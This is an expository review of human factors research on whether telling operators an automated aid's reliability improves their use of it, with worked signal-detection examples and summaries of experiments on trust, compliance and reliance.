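# Telling Operators How Reliable an Automated Aid Is Versus Letting Them Learn It from Experience

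## What does it mean to state an aid's reliability, and how is good use of it measured?

In human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, an automated aid is a device or program that takes over part of a person's task. Many aids diagnose a situation from raw data and give a recommendation to an operator, who still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Examples include cockpit collision warnings and software that flags suspicious patches on medical images. Every such aid is sometimes wrong. Operators can miss useful help by ignoring a good aid or make errors by following a poor one, so it matters how they learn their aid's reliability and whether knowing it changes what they do.

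In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, Knocton (2020) ran an experiment on searching sonar images of the seabed for mines with a program that draws a box around anything it classifies as a mine. Knocton notes that designers typically set such programs to flag generously to reduce the risk of missing a target, and that the many false alarms that result tend to lower operators' trust in the program and their use of it.

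A manual, a trainer or a line on the screen can tell a new operator how reliable the program is, with a figure such as "correct in 70% of images". This figure is the stated reliability. She can also learn from experience by noticing how often a box turns out to hold a mine. For this she needs outcome feedback, which means being shown the right answer after she has decided. In mine hunting the answer may come late or never, because a diver or a vehicle has to go and look. Perceived reliability is her own estimate of how often the program is correct, however she arrived at it.

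### One hundred images

The figure of 70% leaves a good deal open. Suppose the program classifies 100 images, half of which contain a mine, with these results:

| | Mine present | No mine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program marks a mine | 40 hits | 20 false alarms | 60 |
| Program marks nothing | 10 misses | 30 correct rejections | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A designer could take any of the following figures from that table and state it truthfully.

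| Figure | Share of... | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | all images that the program classifies correctly | (40 + 30) / 100 | 70% |
| Hit rate | mines that it marks | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| Miss rate | mines that it passes over | 10 / 50 | 20% |
| Correct-rejection rate | mine-free images that it leaves unmarked | 30 / 50 | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | mine-free images that it marks | 20 / 50 | 40% |
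| Positive predictive value (PPV) | alarms that are correct | 40 / 60 | 0.67 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | "nothing there" reports that are correct | 30 / 40 | 0.75 |

Hit rate and PPV are easy to confuse. Hit rate is the 40 hits divided by the 50 mines, and PPV is the same 40 hits divided by the 60 alarms. The operator needs PPV, because she doesn't know which images hold mines and has to judge whether to believe each box she sees. If a designer writes "80% reliable", meaning the hit rate, and she takes it to mean that 80% of boxes hold a mine, her estimate is 13 points too high, since the PPV is 67%.

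Overall reliability has a different weakness because it does not distinguish misses from false alarms. A more cautious program with 30 hits, 20 misses, 10 false alarms and 40 correct rejections would also be correct in 70 images out of 100, but it would miss twice as many mines.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for deciding on noisy evidence, pulls apart two properties that the percentages mix together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person or an aid separates signal (mines) from noise (everything else). Response bias, written c, is a leaning towards "yes" or "no". Both come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, after a function z converts each proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations:

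d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09

c = −½ [z(0.80) + z(0.40)] = −½ (0.84 − 0.25) = −0.29

A d′ of 0 is chance performance, and Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how operators depend on such aids, puts near-perfect performance at about 5. A negative c means a bias towards marking. The cautious program has the same d′ of 1.09 and a c of +0.29, so the two programs are equally good at telling mines from rocks and differ only in how much evidence triggers a box. A designer can change c by moving the threshold, but raising d′ requires better data or algorithms.

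### When mines become rare

Half the images in the table contain a mine. No real stretch of seabed looks like that. Let p be the base rate, the share of images that contain a mine, and hold the hit rate at 0.80 and the false-alarm rate at 0.40. Then

PPV = 0.80p / [0.80p + 0.40(1 − p)]

With fewer mines there are fewer hits, while the growing crowd of mine-free images goes on producing false alarms at the same rate. Per 1,000 images:

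| Mines | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Overall reliability | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 320 | 80 | 240 | 360 | 68% | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 360 | 540 | 62% | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 396 | 594 | 60% | 0.02 | 0.997 |

The program is the same in every row. At 10 mines per 1,000 images, 49 boxes in 50 are empty, and an operator who expected two in three to contain mines would probably conclude that the program had broken. The row with 400 mines matches Schuler's worked example. Schuler also describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) with an alarm that had the same d′ of 1.09. They changed only the base rate, which produced PPVs from 0.10 up to 0.90 and corresponding NPVs from 0.98 down to 0.41.

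Overall reliability varies less than PPV, but it is nearly useless for judging an aid's quality when targets are rare. With 10 mines per 1,000 images, a program that never drew a box would be correct on 99% of them.

This makes it hard to copy a figure from a test report into a manual. Experimenters usually raise the base rate, as Schuler points out, because real hazards are too infrequent to study in a laboratory session, so a PPV from such a test is a poor guide to the PPV at sea. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are more likely to hold, at least if the mines and the clutter look alike in both places, but an operator who has only those two must know the local base rate and calculate the PPV as above. She could use a PPV directly, but it would go out of date when she moved to another stretch of water. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) blamed false alarms for much of the neglect of automation,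 and traced them to designers who ignored the base rate when they traded false alarms against misses.

### What the operator does with a report

Dependence means acting on what the aid reports. It includes compliance and reliance, a distinction that Schuler takes from work by Meyer. Compliance is acting on an alarm, as when the box appears and the operator calls in a mine. Reliance is not acting because the aid gives no alarm, as when no box appears and she moves on to the next image. Much of the literature uses "reliance" for both, which makes some papers hard to compare.

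Compliance should follow PPV, and reliance NPV. The evidence is mixed on whether operators keep the two separate in practice. Some experiments found separate effects, with false alarms reducing compliance and misses reducing reliance. But in an experiment by Dixon and colleagues (2007), which Schuler reviews, an aid prone to false alarms also affected how people responded when it was silent.

Often the operator has a further option, cross-checking, which means looking at the raw information before she accepts or rejects the report. On the 100 images, suppose that she follows every report blindly. She is correct 70 times. If she cross-checks all 60 alarms, and her checks are perfect, she removes the 20 false alarms and reaches 90. If she checks the 40 silences instead, she recovers the 10 missed mines and reaches 80. A check of an alarm uncovers an error one time in three and a check of a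 silence one time in four, which are simply 1 − PPV and 1 − NPV. At 100 mines per 1,000 images the yield changes completely: four checks in five on alarms uncover an error, against one in 28 on silences. Checks take time and attention, so an operator who knows these values can decide where to spend them. (Real checks are imperfect. If she could read every image without error, she would have no need of the program.)

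### Four things a study can measure

Researchers measure one or more of four outcomes when they test whether it helps to tell operators an aid's reliability. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from treating these outcomes as if they were the same.

Perceived reliability is the operator's belief about how often the aid is right, measured by asking, for example, "In what percentage of images was the program correct?" Trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire. *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as a person's attitude that someone or something else will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Dependence is behaviour, measured from a log of what the operator accepted, rejected and checked. Joint performance is what the operator and aid achieve together, measured by the accuracy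 or d′ of the final decisions, the time they took and how well the operator did any second task.

Lee and See use Ajzen and Fishbein's framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. A stated reliability figure informs the operator's beliefs, but each later step depends only loosely on the one before it.

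An operator may believe the 70% and trust the program no more than before, because the figure describes only performance, meaning what the automation does and how well. According to Lee and See, people also base trust on process (how the program reaches its results, and whether that looks sensible) and purpose (why someone built it, and whether they are using it for that). An operator may also trust the program and still not use it, because she has no time to consult it or thinks the effort outweighs the benefit.

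An operator can change how much she depends on an aid without changing her performance. Suppose that she and a program are each correct on 70 images in 100 and that their errors are independent. They disagree on 42 images, and each is right on 21 of those. If she switches from always keeping her own answer to always adopting the program's, her dependence changes as much as possible, but her score remains 70. Something similar can happen with real participants. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an aid reported whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation, rather than how reliable it was overall. When confidence was lower, participants accepted less of both the correct and the incorrect advice, and they did no better overall than the group without this information.

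Calibration is how closely a person's trust in an aid, or her perception of its reliability, matches what the aid can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. An operator has poor resolution if she gives nearly the same rating to a program that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is whether her trust attaches to particular functions and moments. For example, she might trust the program when it marks nothing but doubt the boxes it draws, or trust it less over rocky ground. She cannot develop trust that specific from a single overall percentage.

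Calibration is easier to define than to score. If an operator estimates that a program is correct 60% of the time and it is correct 70% of the time, the estimate is ten percentage points too low. But a trust rating of 5 on a 7-point scale has no correct value to compare it with. An experimenter can show at most that ratings rise and fall with reliability, which is closer to resolution.

### Good use compared with what?

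Parasuraman and Riley supplied the usual terms for poor use of automation, which are misuse for overreliance and disuse for neglect or underuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. The labels are harder to apply to an aid that is right 70% of the time, because someone has to decide how much use would have been appropriate.

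Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, studied misuse and disuse through operators' trust. In Schuler's version of their standard, disuse is distrusting an aid that is more accurate than the operator is unaided, and misuse is trusting one that is less accurate. Tatasciore and colleagues apply the terms to each piece of advice, so accepting incorrect advice is misuse and rejecting correct advice is disuse.

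These definitions can lead to opposite judgements of the same person. Suppose an operator working alone is correct on 80 images in 100, the program is correct on 70, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 38 images, of which she is right on 24 and the program on 14. If she always keeps her own answer, she scores 80, which is better than the program's 70, so she has used the aid acceptably by the comparison with unaided accuracy. A case-by-case count, however, gives 14 instances of disuse. If she were correct on only 60 images alone, adopting every recommendation would raise her score to 70, but the case-by-case count would give 30 instances of misuse. She could avoid them only by knowing which 30 recommendations were wrong, and an overall percentage does not include that information. The comparison with what she could do alone therefore seems the fairer test of the effect of a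 stated figure. It is not a demanding one, since signal detection theory has rules for weighting her judgement and the aid's by their sensitivities that can be more accurate than either alone.

Some researchers still want the stricter test. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments on decisions made with AI advice and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people use the advice appropriately. Of 729 search results, only 22 papers met their criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate use. They also object to simple agreement as a measure, because an operator who gives the same answer as the program may have deferred to it or reached that answer herself, and the log is the same in both cases.

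The common remedy is to record the operator's answer, show her the advice, and let her answer again. Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies that use this sequence. It gives the experimenter an unaided answer for every case, but it is somewhat less realistic, because an operator on watch does not normally commit to an answer before she looks at the screen. The alternative is to have a separate group work without the aid, which keeps the task natural but gives only an average for comparison.

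Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared aided with manual performance across 35 data points from 20 studies to estimate how good an aid must generally be. According to Schuler's summary, they found that diagnostic aids began to do more good than harm at a reliability of about 0.70, which is the reliability of the program with the 100 images. This value is an average over many tasks, and reliability explained 41% of the variation, so the break-even point for a particular operator could be well above or below it. For example, someone who finds nearly every mine unaided gains little from a program with 0.80 reliability.

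Accuracy is not always the right score either. At 100 mines per 1,000 images, the program draws 440 boxes, and 80 of them hold mines. An operator who ignored every box and reported no mines would be correct on 90% of images, compared with the program's 62%, but would miss every mine. If she instead inspected all 440 boxes, she would find 80 mines and make 360 wasted inspections. That is the better policy whenever missing a mine is worse than making four and a half wasted inspections, which it surely is. An observer who knew only that 82% of the boxes she inspected held no mine might well call this misuse.

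Good use of an aid is even harder to score when operators have a second task. Schuler's participants did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them detect threats, and they gave up some detection accuracy to attend more to the tracking. This looks like a failure to check the aid if only detection is scored, but they did it to perform better on the two tasks combined.

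## What do operators learn about an aid's reliability from experience alone?

An operator whom nobody has told how reliable her aid is can only work it out from the cases she sees. Suppose the conditions are as good as they get: someone shows her the right answer after every case, she remembers every result, and the aid's reliability never changes. Her estimate will still be rough for some time. If the aid's reliability is r and she has seen n cases, the standard error of her estimate (roughly, the typical gap between the share she has seen it get right and the truth) is

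√[r(1 − r) / n]

For an aid that is correct 75% of the time, the standard error of the success rate an operator observes is about 9 percentage points after 25 cases and 4 after 100. Halving the error takes four times as many cases.

With a highly reliable aid, errors are so rare that whether an operator sees any is a matter of luck. An aid that is 95% reliable makes no errors in 20 cases about 36% of the time (0.95^20). About 26% of the time it makes two or more, which would suggest a reliability of 90% or worse. Operators with identical aids could therefore reasonably form quite different opinions after their first 20 cases. Even an aid that is only 86% reliable has a 5% chance of making no errors in 20 cases, so an error-free run doesn't rule out much.

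Rare targets slow learning further. Suppose the mine-hunting program searches water with 10 mines per 1,000 images. An operator who works through all 1,000 sees 404 boxes, enough to learn that nearly all are empty. But her estimate of the hit rate is based on only ten mines, so its standard error is about 13 points, and she can make it only if somebody later finds the two mines that the program missed. If she inspects every box but no unmarked images, she will learn the PPV but nothing about the NPV.

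### When nobody shows her the answer

Without outcome feedback, an operator can judge the aid only by comparing its answers with her own. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and the aid 95%, on a task with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (76% of cases) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree on 77% of cases. If she treats her own answers as the truth, she would estimate the aid's reliability at 77% instead of 95%.

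Let a be her accuracy and A the share of cases on which they agree. Then

A = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

With a at 0.80, agreement is 50% for an aid that guesses and 80% for an aid that is never wrong, so the whole range of possible quality squeezes into 30 points. She can undo the squeeze by solving for r:

r = (A + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

which gives (0.77 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.95. But the formula needs her own accuracy, and without feedback she doesn't know that either. If she believes she is right 90% of the time, it gives 84%. Even if she knows her accuracy exactly, she needs about ten times as many cases to estimate the 95% from agreement as she would from outcomes, because dividing by 0.60 magnifies the noise.

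The assumption of independent errors matters a lot here. If a half-buried mine fools both the operator and the program, they agree on it, and the program seems more reliable than it is. A program that was right 80% of the time and made exactly the same mistakes as the operator would always agree with her and seem perfect.

### When the answer follows every case

Hutchinson, Strickland, Loft and colleagues came close to the ideal conditions in a series of experiments on classifying ships. Strickland and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three of them, with 240 students in all. For each vessel on a simulated maritime display, students used a set of rules to choose one of six types and rated their confidence. They then saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned the correct answer. Finally, they used a slider to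 rate how likely the aid's next classification was to be correct.

In the first experiment, the aid was correct on 90% of the first 40 vessels for one group and 60% for the other. On the remaining 80 vessels, it was correct 75% of the time for both groups. Nobody told the students how reliable the aid was or that its reliability would change.

Their first estimates were too low. After the switch, both groups' estimates moved towards 75% but did not reach it. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because after 80 cases one person counting carefully should be within about 5 points, and a group's average should be much closer. The slider may explain some of it, because it reset to 50% before each judgement and could have pulled answers towards the middle.

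The latest case also had a strong effect. Students gave lower estimates just after the aid had been wrong than just after it had been right. This would make sense where reliability drifts, since recent cases then say more about the next one. In this experiment it was a mistake. The experimenters had fixed the number of errors in each block of eight vessels, so an error slightly raised the chance that the next recommendation would be correct. (In a block with one error, everything after it was certain to be correct.)

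The other two experiments used bigger changes. In one, reliability alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels, while a comparison group's aid stayed at 75%. In the other, reliability began at 90%, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% (depending on the group) for 40 vessels, and then recovered. Students in this experiment heard at the start that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past, so they weren't learning from experience alone. Estimates again followed the changes with a lag.

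### How people revise their estimates

A perfect counter would treat every case equally. Her estimate would be

(p + number correct) / (p + q + number of cases)

where p and q express what she believed beforehand, as if she had already seen the aid succeed p times and fail q times. Each new case then matters less than the one before it. If she has seen 32 correct answers in 40, one more error takes her estimate from 80% to 78%, leaving p and q aside.

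The main alternative that Strickland and colleagues tested is the delta rule, which has a long record in research on learning:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and the learning rate, α, is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2, one error lowers an estimate of 80% to 64%, and three correct answers in a row raise it to 82%. The more recent a case is, the more it affects the estimate.

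No single learning rate works well in every situation. At a rate of 0.2, the estimate behaves like an average over about the last nine cases, so for an aid that stays 75% reliable it would keep fluctuating by some 14 points however long the operator worked. At 0.02 it would be much steadier, but a fifth of any initial misjudgement would remain after 80 cases. The "two-kernel" version of the rule combines a slow-changing estimate with a fast-changing one. The operator reports the slow estimate by default and switches to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that the aid has changed.

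Strickland and colleagues also fitted several other models:

- Three memory models, in which the operator recalls a small sample of past cases. In one she recalls a single case, most likely a recent one. In another she uses either the latest case or the average of all of them. In the third she looks for earlier moments when the aid had just had the same short run of successes and failures, and remembers what came next.
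- A model in which she keeps her estimate until the evidence shows that it is broken, and then recounts from the point where she thinks the aid changed.
- A baseline in which she never updates at all.

They compared the models with a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-kernel rule came first in seven of the eight conditions and second in the other, because of one participant's odd responses. The ordinary delta rule did fairly well, but it understated the effect of the latest case, and raising its learning rate made it miss the longer trend. Perfect counting did badly because it gives the latest case no special weight.

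Those results are for whole groups, and individuals varied a great deal. For 83% of participants, one model clearly fit better than the rest. Among them, one of the two delta rules fit best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition, the baseline with no learning for 7% to 47%, and perfect counting for no more than 9%. Some of the students who never updated may not have been trying. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes a model that uses personal characteristics to predict how a person's trust will develop with use, including whether it is likely to depart from a Bayesian pattern. The model was accurate 70% of the time.

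The students in the ship experiments were probably unusually attentive, because they had only one task, saw no more than 160 vessels, and were asked about the aid's reliability after every one. Strickland and colleagues suggest that operators with other work to do may stop tracking the aid's reliability during busy periods and rely on what they already believed about it.

### Failures, successes and silent decline

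Trust also changes from case to case. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested 75 people on recognising pictures they had seen earlier. The experimenters told them the aid was imperfect but not how imperfect. For each of 40 pairs of pictures, participants chose one, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final choice was right, and rated their trust from 0 to 100.

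A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. An unbiased learner would show the same asymmetry, although researchers often describe it as a bias towards bad news. Under the delta rule, an operator who believes that an aid is 80% reliable lowers her estimate by 0.8α after a failure and raises it by only 0.2α after a success, where α is her learning rate, because the failure is further from what she expected. That is a ratio of four to one, and the ratios in this experiment were mostly smaller.

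Two other effects are harder to explain if participants were only counting the aid's right and wrong recommendations. After a wrong recommendation, trust fell more when the participant also ended up with the wrong answer (5.0 points) than when they overrode the aid (3.7). After a correct one, trust rose more when the aid saved the participant from a mistake (1.9) than when it confirmed their choice (1.2). The aid was equally accurate within each pair, so participants seem to have judged it partly by their own results.

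Even so, average trust was higher for the more reliable aids. After the 40 trials, it was 57 for the aid with 70% reliability, 74 at 80% and 82 at 90%. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* also reports that people who watched a model work trusted it more when it was correct 90% of the time than when it was correct 60% of the time.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses data that Tan and colleagues published in 2026. Sixty people monitored an aid that began at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. The longer they watched, the smaller the loss needed for half of them to report a failure. Over the longer periods, however, the loss needed was larger when the aid had started at 90% than when it had started at 75%.

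Statistically, the opposite should happen, because a drop from a higher starting reliability is easier to detect. Over 100 cases, an aid that drops from 90% to 85% makes about 15 errors instead of 10, a difference of 1.7 standard errors. An aid that drops from 75% to 70% makes about 30 instead of 25, a difference of only 1.2. The likely reason it doesn't is that people react more to the number of errors they have seen than to the change in that number, and the better aid makes few errors even after it gets worse. The reanalysis also found that reports rose more steeply with each percentage point lost from the 90% start, which is consistent with the signal being clearer there and people being slower to call it a failure.

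### What changes in behaviour over a session

Operators can learn from experience which kind of report from an aid to doubt, though this learning may show only in their behavior. In *Understanding reliance on automation*, Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues (2014) had 60 younger and 60 older adults drive a simulated combine harvester with an imperfect obstacle detector. Participants whose detector mostly gave false alarms came to rely less on its alarms and more on its silences, while those whose detector mostly missed obstacles did the reverse. Older adults made the same adjustments more slowly.

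The order of errors may matter as well as their number. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a dissertation that used the same kind of simulation, Sanchez (2006) complained that earlier researchers had described aids almost entirely by their error rate and nearly ignored how errors were spread over time. The latest case had a strong effect in the ship experiments, which gives some reason to agree. Two aids that each made five errors in 100 cases would leave different impressions if one made them all at the start and the other all at the end.

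Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* has the clearest record of how dependence develops. Its 41 students did 100 ten-second trials in which they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target and also looked for people in four photographs. They could see only one display at a time, and switching took half a second. An aid announced "danger" or "safe" for the photographs. It was correct in 80 trials, with a PPV of 0.70 and an NPV of 0.84. Nobody told the students these figures, but they received feedback on their performance after each trial.

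In the table, blind compliance is the share of alarms on which a student reported a threat without looking at the photographs. Blind reliance is the share of silences on which she neither looked nor reported anything.

| Trials | Blind compliance | Blind reliance | Tracking score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 156 | 102 |
| 26–50 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 182 | 99 |
| 51–75 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 200 | 100 |
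| 76–100 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 202 | 99 |

Hardly any of the students were probability matching, which means following the aid about as often as it is right, even though the group's average rates of following it rose towards the PPV and the NPV. By the last quarter, 31 of the 41 students blindly followed either more than 90% of alarms or fewer than 10%, and the two groups were almost equal in size. For silences, 20 students blindly relied on more than 90% and 6 on fewer than 10%.

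Given the scoring, the split seems fairly sensible. A student who reported a threat on every alarm without looking would lose all five detection points on three alarms in ten, an average of 1.5 points per alarm. Doing nothing on every silence would lose about 0.8 points per silence. But looking at the photographs took time from a tracking task worth up to ten points a trial, so checking silences was probably a poor use of time, and checking alarms was about as good as not checking them. Schuler and Yang call the refusal to follow alarms blindly "extreme disuse", which seems harsh for students who may just have been checking them.

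It is less clear whether the students were learning about the aid. Their detection scores stayed level while their tracking scores rose, so they may have learned that effort on tracking was better rewarded, or grown tired of switching displays. Schuler and Yang did not ask the students to estimate the aid's reliability, and every student had the same aid. A second group with a less reliable aid would have helped, because the two groups would behave differently only if they were learning about the aid.

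### When reliability drifts

Heather Neyedli's group at Dalhousie University has run experiments in which an aid gradually becomes more or less reliable. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people whether an image contained more orange or more blue. Participants saw an automated recommendation but got no feedback on the answers. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another.

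Trust started high in the group whose aid got worse and declined along with the aid, but it also declined in the group whose aid got better. Someone who is right on 70% of these images would agree with a guessing aid 50% of the time and with a perfect aid only 70% of the time, so an improvement would be hard to notice. That does not explain why trust fell. Rittenberg and colleagues also found that the aid's reliability influenced trust more when people were more confident in themselves. This would fit if confident people were also more accurate, because an accurate operator's rate of agreement with the aid tracks its reliability more closely.

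Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability even as their trust declined, which could mean that they were still depending on it. It could not show that they had noticed the change. Suppose that a person is right a of the time on her own and always gives way on the same share s of disagreements, whatever the aid's quality. If she gives way equally often whether she was right or wrong, her final accuracy is

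a + s(r − a)

An operator's accuracy can rise with an aid's reliability even if she has learned nothing about that reliability. If she follows the aid on 40% of trials regardless of how reliable it is, and is right 70% of the time on the rest, her overall accuracy rises linearly from 62% to 82% as the aid's reliability goes from 50% to 100%.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) directly measured how much 80 online participants depended on an aid whose reliability either rose or fell by 50 points over the session. Participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Dependence was the share of disagreements on which they switched to the aid's answer. Trust did not change in either group. Dependence rose by about 2 points per block of 50 trials when the aid was improving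 and fell by about 3 when it was getting worse. Neither trend was statistically clear alone, but the difference between them was. Over the session, dependence changed by only 10 or 15 points, much less than reliability did.

Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that dependence can change without a change in trust. That may be right, but people could also switch to a better aid's answers more often without having learned anything about the aid. If a person is right on 70 of 100 images, a perfect aid will contradict her on the 30 she got wrong, while an aid that guesses at random will contradict her on about 50, including about 35 she got right. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a good aid contradicts her mostly when she is already unsure, and she switches to its answer more often, even if her opinion of the aid hasn't changed.

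Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the drift with another 80 participants and showed them the correct answer after every trial, so they could see how often the aid was right. Trust still did not follow reliability. People who began with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who began with the guessing aid, even at the end, when the first group's aid was guessing and the second group's had become perfect. Performance followed the aid's reliability in both groups, and more steeply in the group that started with the perfect aid. In the formula above, a steeper slope means a larger s, so that group probably deferred to the aid more often throughout.

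The result needs some caution. Holland and Neyedli tested the difference between the groups with 452 degrees of freedom, far more than a sample of 80 people allows, so they seem to have treated repeated measurements from the same person as independent. That makes the difference look more certain than it is. They also had no randomly assigned group without feedback, and instead compared their results with those of earlier experiments.

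It is still odd that the trust of Holland and Neyedli's participants did not respond to 300 correct answers, when the students in the ship experiments revised their estimates after each answer. This may be partly because the questions differed. The students gave the probability that the next recommendation would be correct, while Holland and Neyedli's participants rated how far they agreed that they could trust the system. People's trust can stay the same when their beliefs about reliability change. Holland and Neyedli did not ask for reliability estimates, so their experiment can't separate people who missed the change in reliability from people who noticed it but did not adjust their trust.

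## Does telling operators the reliability lead to better use of the aid than saying nothing?

Operators learn an aid's reliability slowly from experience, but an instructor can tell them the exact figure in one sentence. To test whether telling them helps, experimenters give two groups the same aid, tell only one group how reliable it is, and compare the groups. Researchers have told their participants quite different things, which partly explains why their results disagree.

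### An aid that can recognise only friends

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, simulated a rifle-mounted device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. The device sends a laser inquiry to the target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet decodes it and replies. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of the Canadian defence project that included this work, explains that the device can identify only targets with working transponders. When no reply comes back, the device can report only "unknown", because the target may be an enemy, a neutral person, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

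Wang and colleagues tested three conditions (no aid, a 67% reliable aid and an 80% reliable aid). They told some participants the aid's reliability and left others to work it out. According to Schuler, the aid was always correct when it reported a friend, and the reliability figure was the positive predictive value (PPV) of the "unknown" response, meaning that 67% or 80% of the targets it called "unknown" were enemies.

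A figure for overall reliability would have misled soldiers here. Suppose a soldier meets 50 enemies and 50 friends, and 25 of the friends have broken transponders. The device reports "friend" 25 times, always correctly, and "unknown" 75 times, of which 50 are enemies. The PPV of "unknown" is therefore 67%, but the device has classified 75 of 100 targets correctly if "unknown" is counted as "enemy". A soldier who heard "75% reliable" and applied it to both responses would doubt a "friend" report that is never wrong and trust "unknown" too much.

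Wang and colleagues measured dependence through response bias. A participant facing an "unknown" target also has the evidence of her own eyes. The device should make her readier to shoot, by an amount that depends on the PPV. If P is the share of "unknown" targets that are enemies, and shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy, the bias that gives the most correct decisions is

c* = ln[(1 − P) / P] / d′

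where d′ is how well she can tell enemies from friends by eye and ln is the natural logarithm. For a participant with a d′ of 1.5, c* is −0.46 when P is 67% and −0.92 when P is 80%. (A negative value is a leaning towards shooting.) If she shoots more readily than c*, she depends on the "unknown" response too much, and if she is more hesitant, she depends on it too little. Bryant presents the method as a remedy for weaknesses in earlier measures. Its advantage over counting agreements is that it separates how well a person sees from how far the device sways her.

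The method needs an agreed price for each kind of error. If shooting a friend is K times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best bias becomes

c* = ln[K(1 − P) / P] / d′

With K at 4 and P at 80%, c* is zero, so the soldier should favor neither response. An experimenter can set K through the scoring rules, but a participant who hates the idea of shooting a friendly soldier, even a simulated one, may use her own value of K, and her score will then look like disuse of the aid.

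Schuler reports that participants who were told the aid's reliability depended on it more appropriately than those who were not. Bryant reports the same result and adds that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. That difficulty is consistent with experiments that gave no figure, and it is a plausible reason for the benefit. Participants who don't know whether an "unknown" target is an enemy two times in three or four times in five can set their bias correctly only by luck.

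Bryant reports that participants in this experiment who thought the aid more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more depended on it more, but beliefs and dependence were not highly correlated. Bryant interprets this as showing that trust links the two, much as in Lee and See's chain from belief to behaviour. The results are consistent with this interpretation but are only weak evidence for it. If belief and trust correlated at 0.5, trust and dependence also correlated at 0.5, and trust accounted for the whole effect of belief on dependence, then belief and dependence would correlate at only 0.25, which might not be detectable in a sample of ordinary size.

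Wang's group then varied how the device was activated and how it gave its response, to test whether differences between the simulated aid and real prototypes mattered. These changes affected participants' trust but generally not their dependence on the device. Measuring only trust would have suggested that these design choices affect how soldiers use the device.

A third experiment, by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, put the reliability information on the display itself instead of in the instructions. (They later published *Beyond identity*, a 2011 article on building reliability information into the same kind of aid.) One display used a graphic that became fainter and more broken up as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. The experiment also compared showing reliability together with the identification and showing it separately. Bryant reports that participants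 told enemies from friends better with the degrading graphic, and depended on the aid more appropriately when reliability and identification appeared together. The d′ in this experiment describes the decisions of participant and device together, so it can improve if participants know when to give the device more weight, even though their eyesight is no better. Because Neyedli and colleagues compared displays, the experiment is better evidence about how to present reliability than about whether to present it.

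### Telling operators about errors and hits

Wang's participants received a figure that matched the decision in front of them, but other researchers have tried cruder statements. In *The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) showed participants pictures of military terrain and asked whether they contained a camouflaged soldier. Some participants had a human adviser and others an automated aid, and half were told how many errors their adviser had made. According to Schuler's summary, participants preferred both kinds of adviser when they knew how reliable it was.

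This preference does not show that operators use the aid better. It might be well founded, since Dzindolet and colleagues judge misuse and disuse by comparing the aid's accuracy with the operator's own, and an operator can work out the aid's accuracy from its error count if she also knows the total number of pictures. But an operator who favored any adviser with a published record would show the same preference, and she would be mistaken if the record were poor. The effect held for both human and machine advisers, which suggests that people respond to disclosure in general and not to anything particular about automation.

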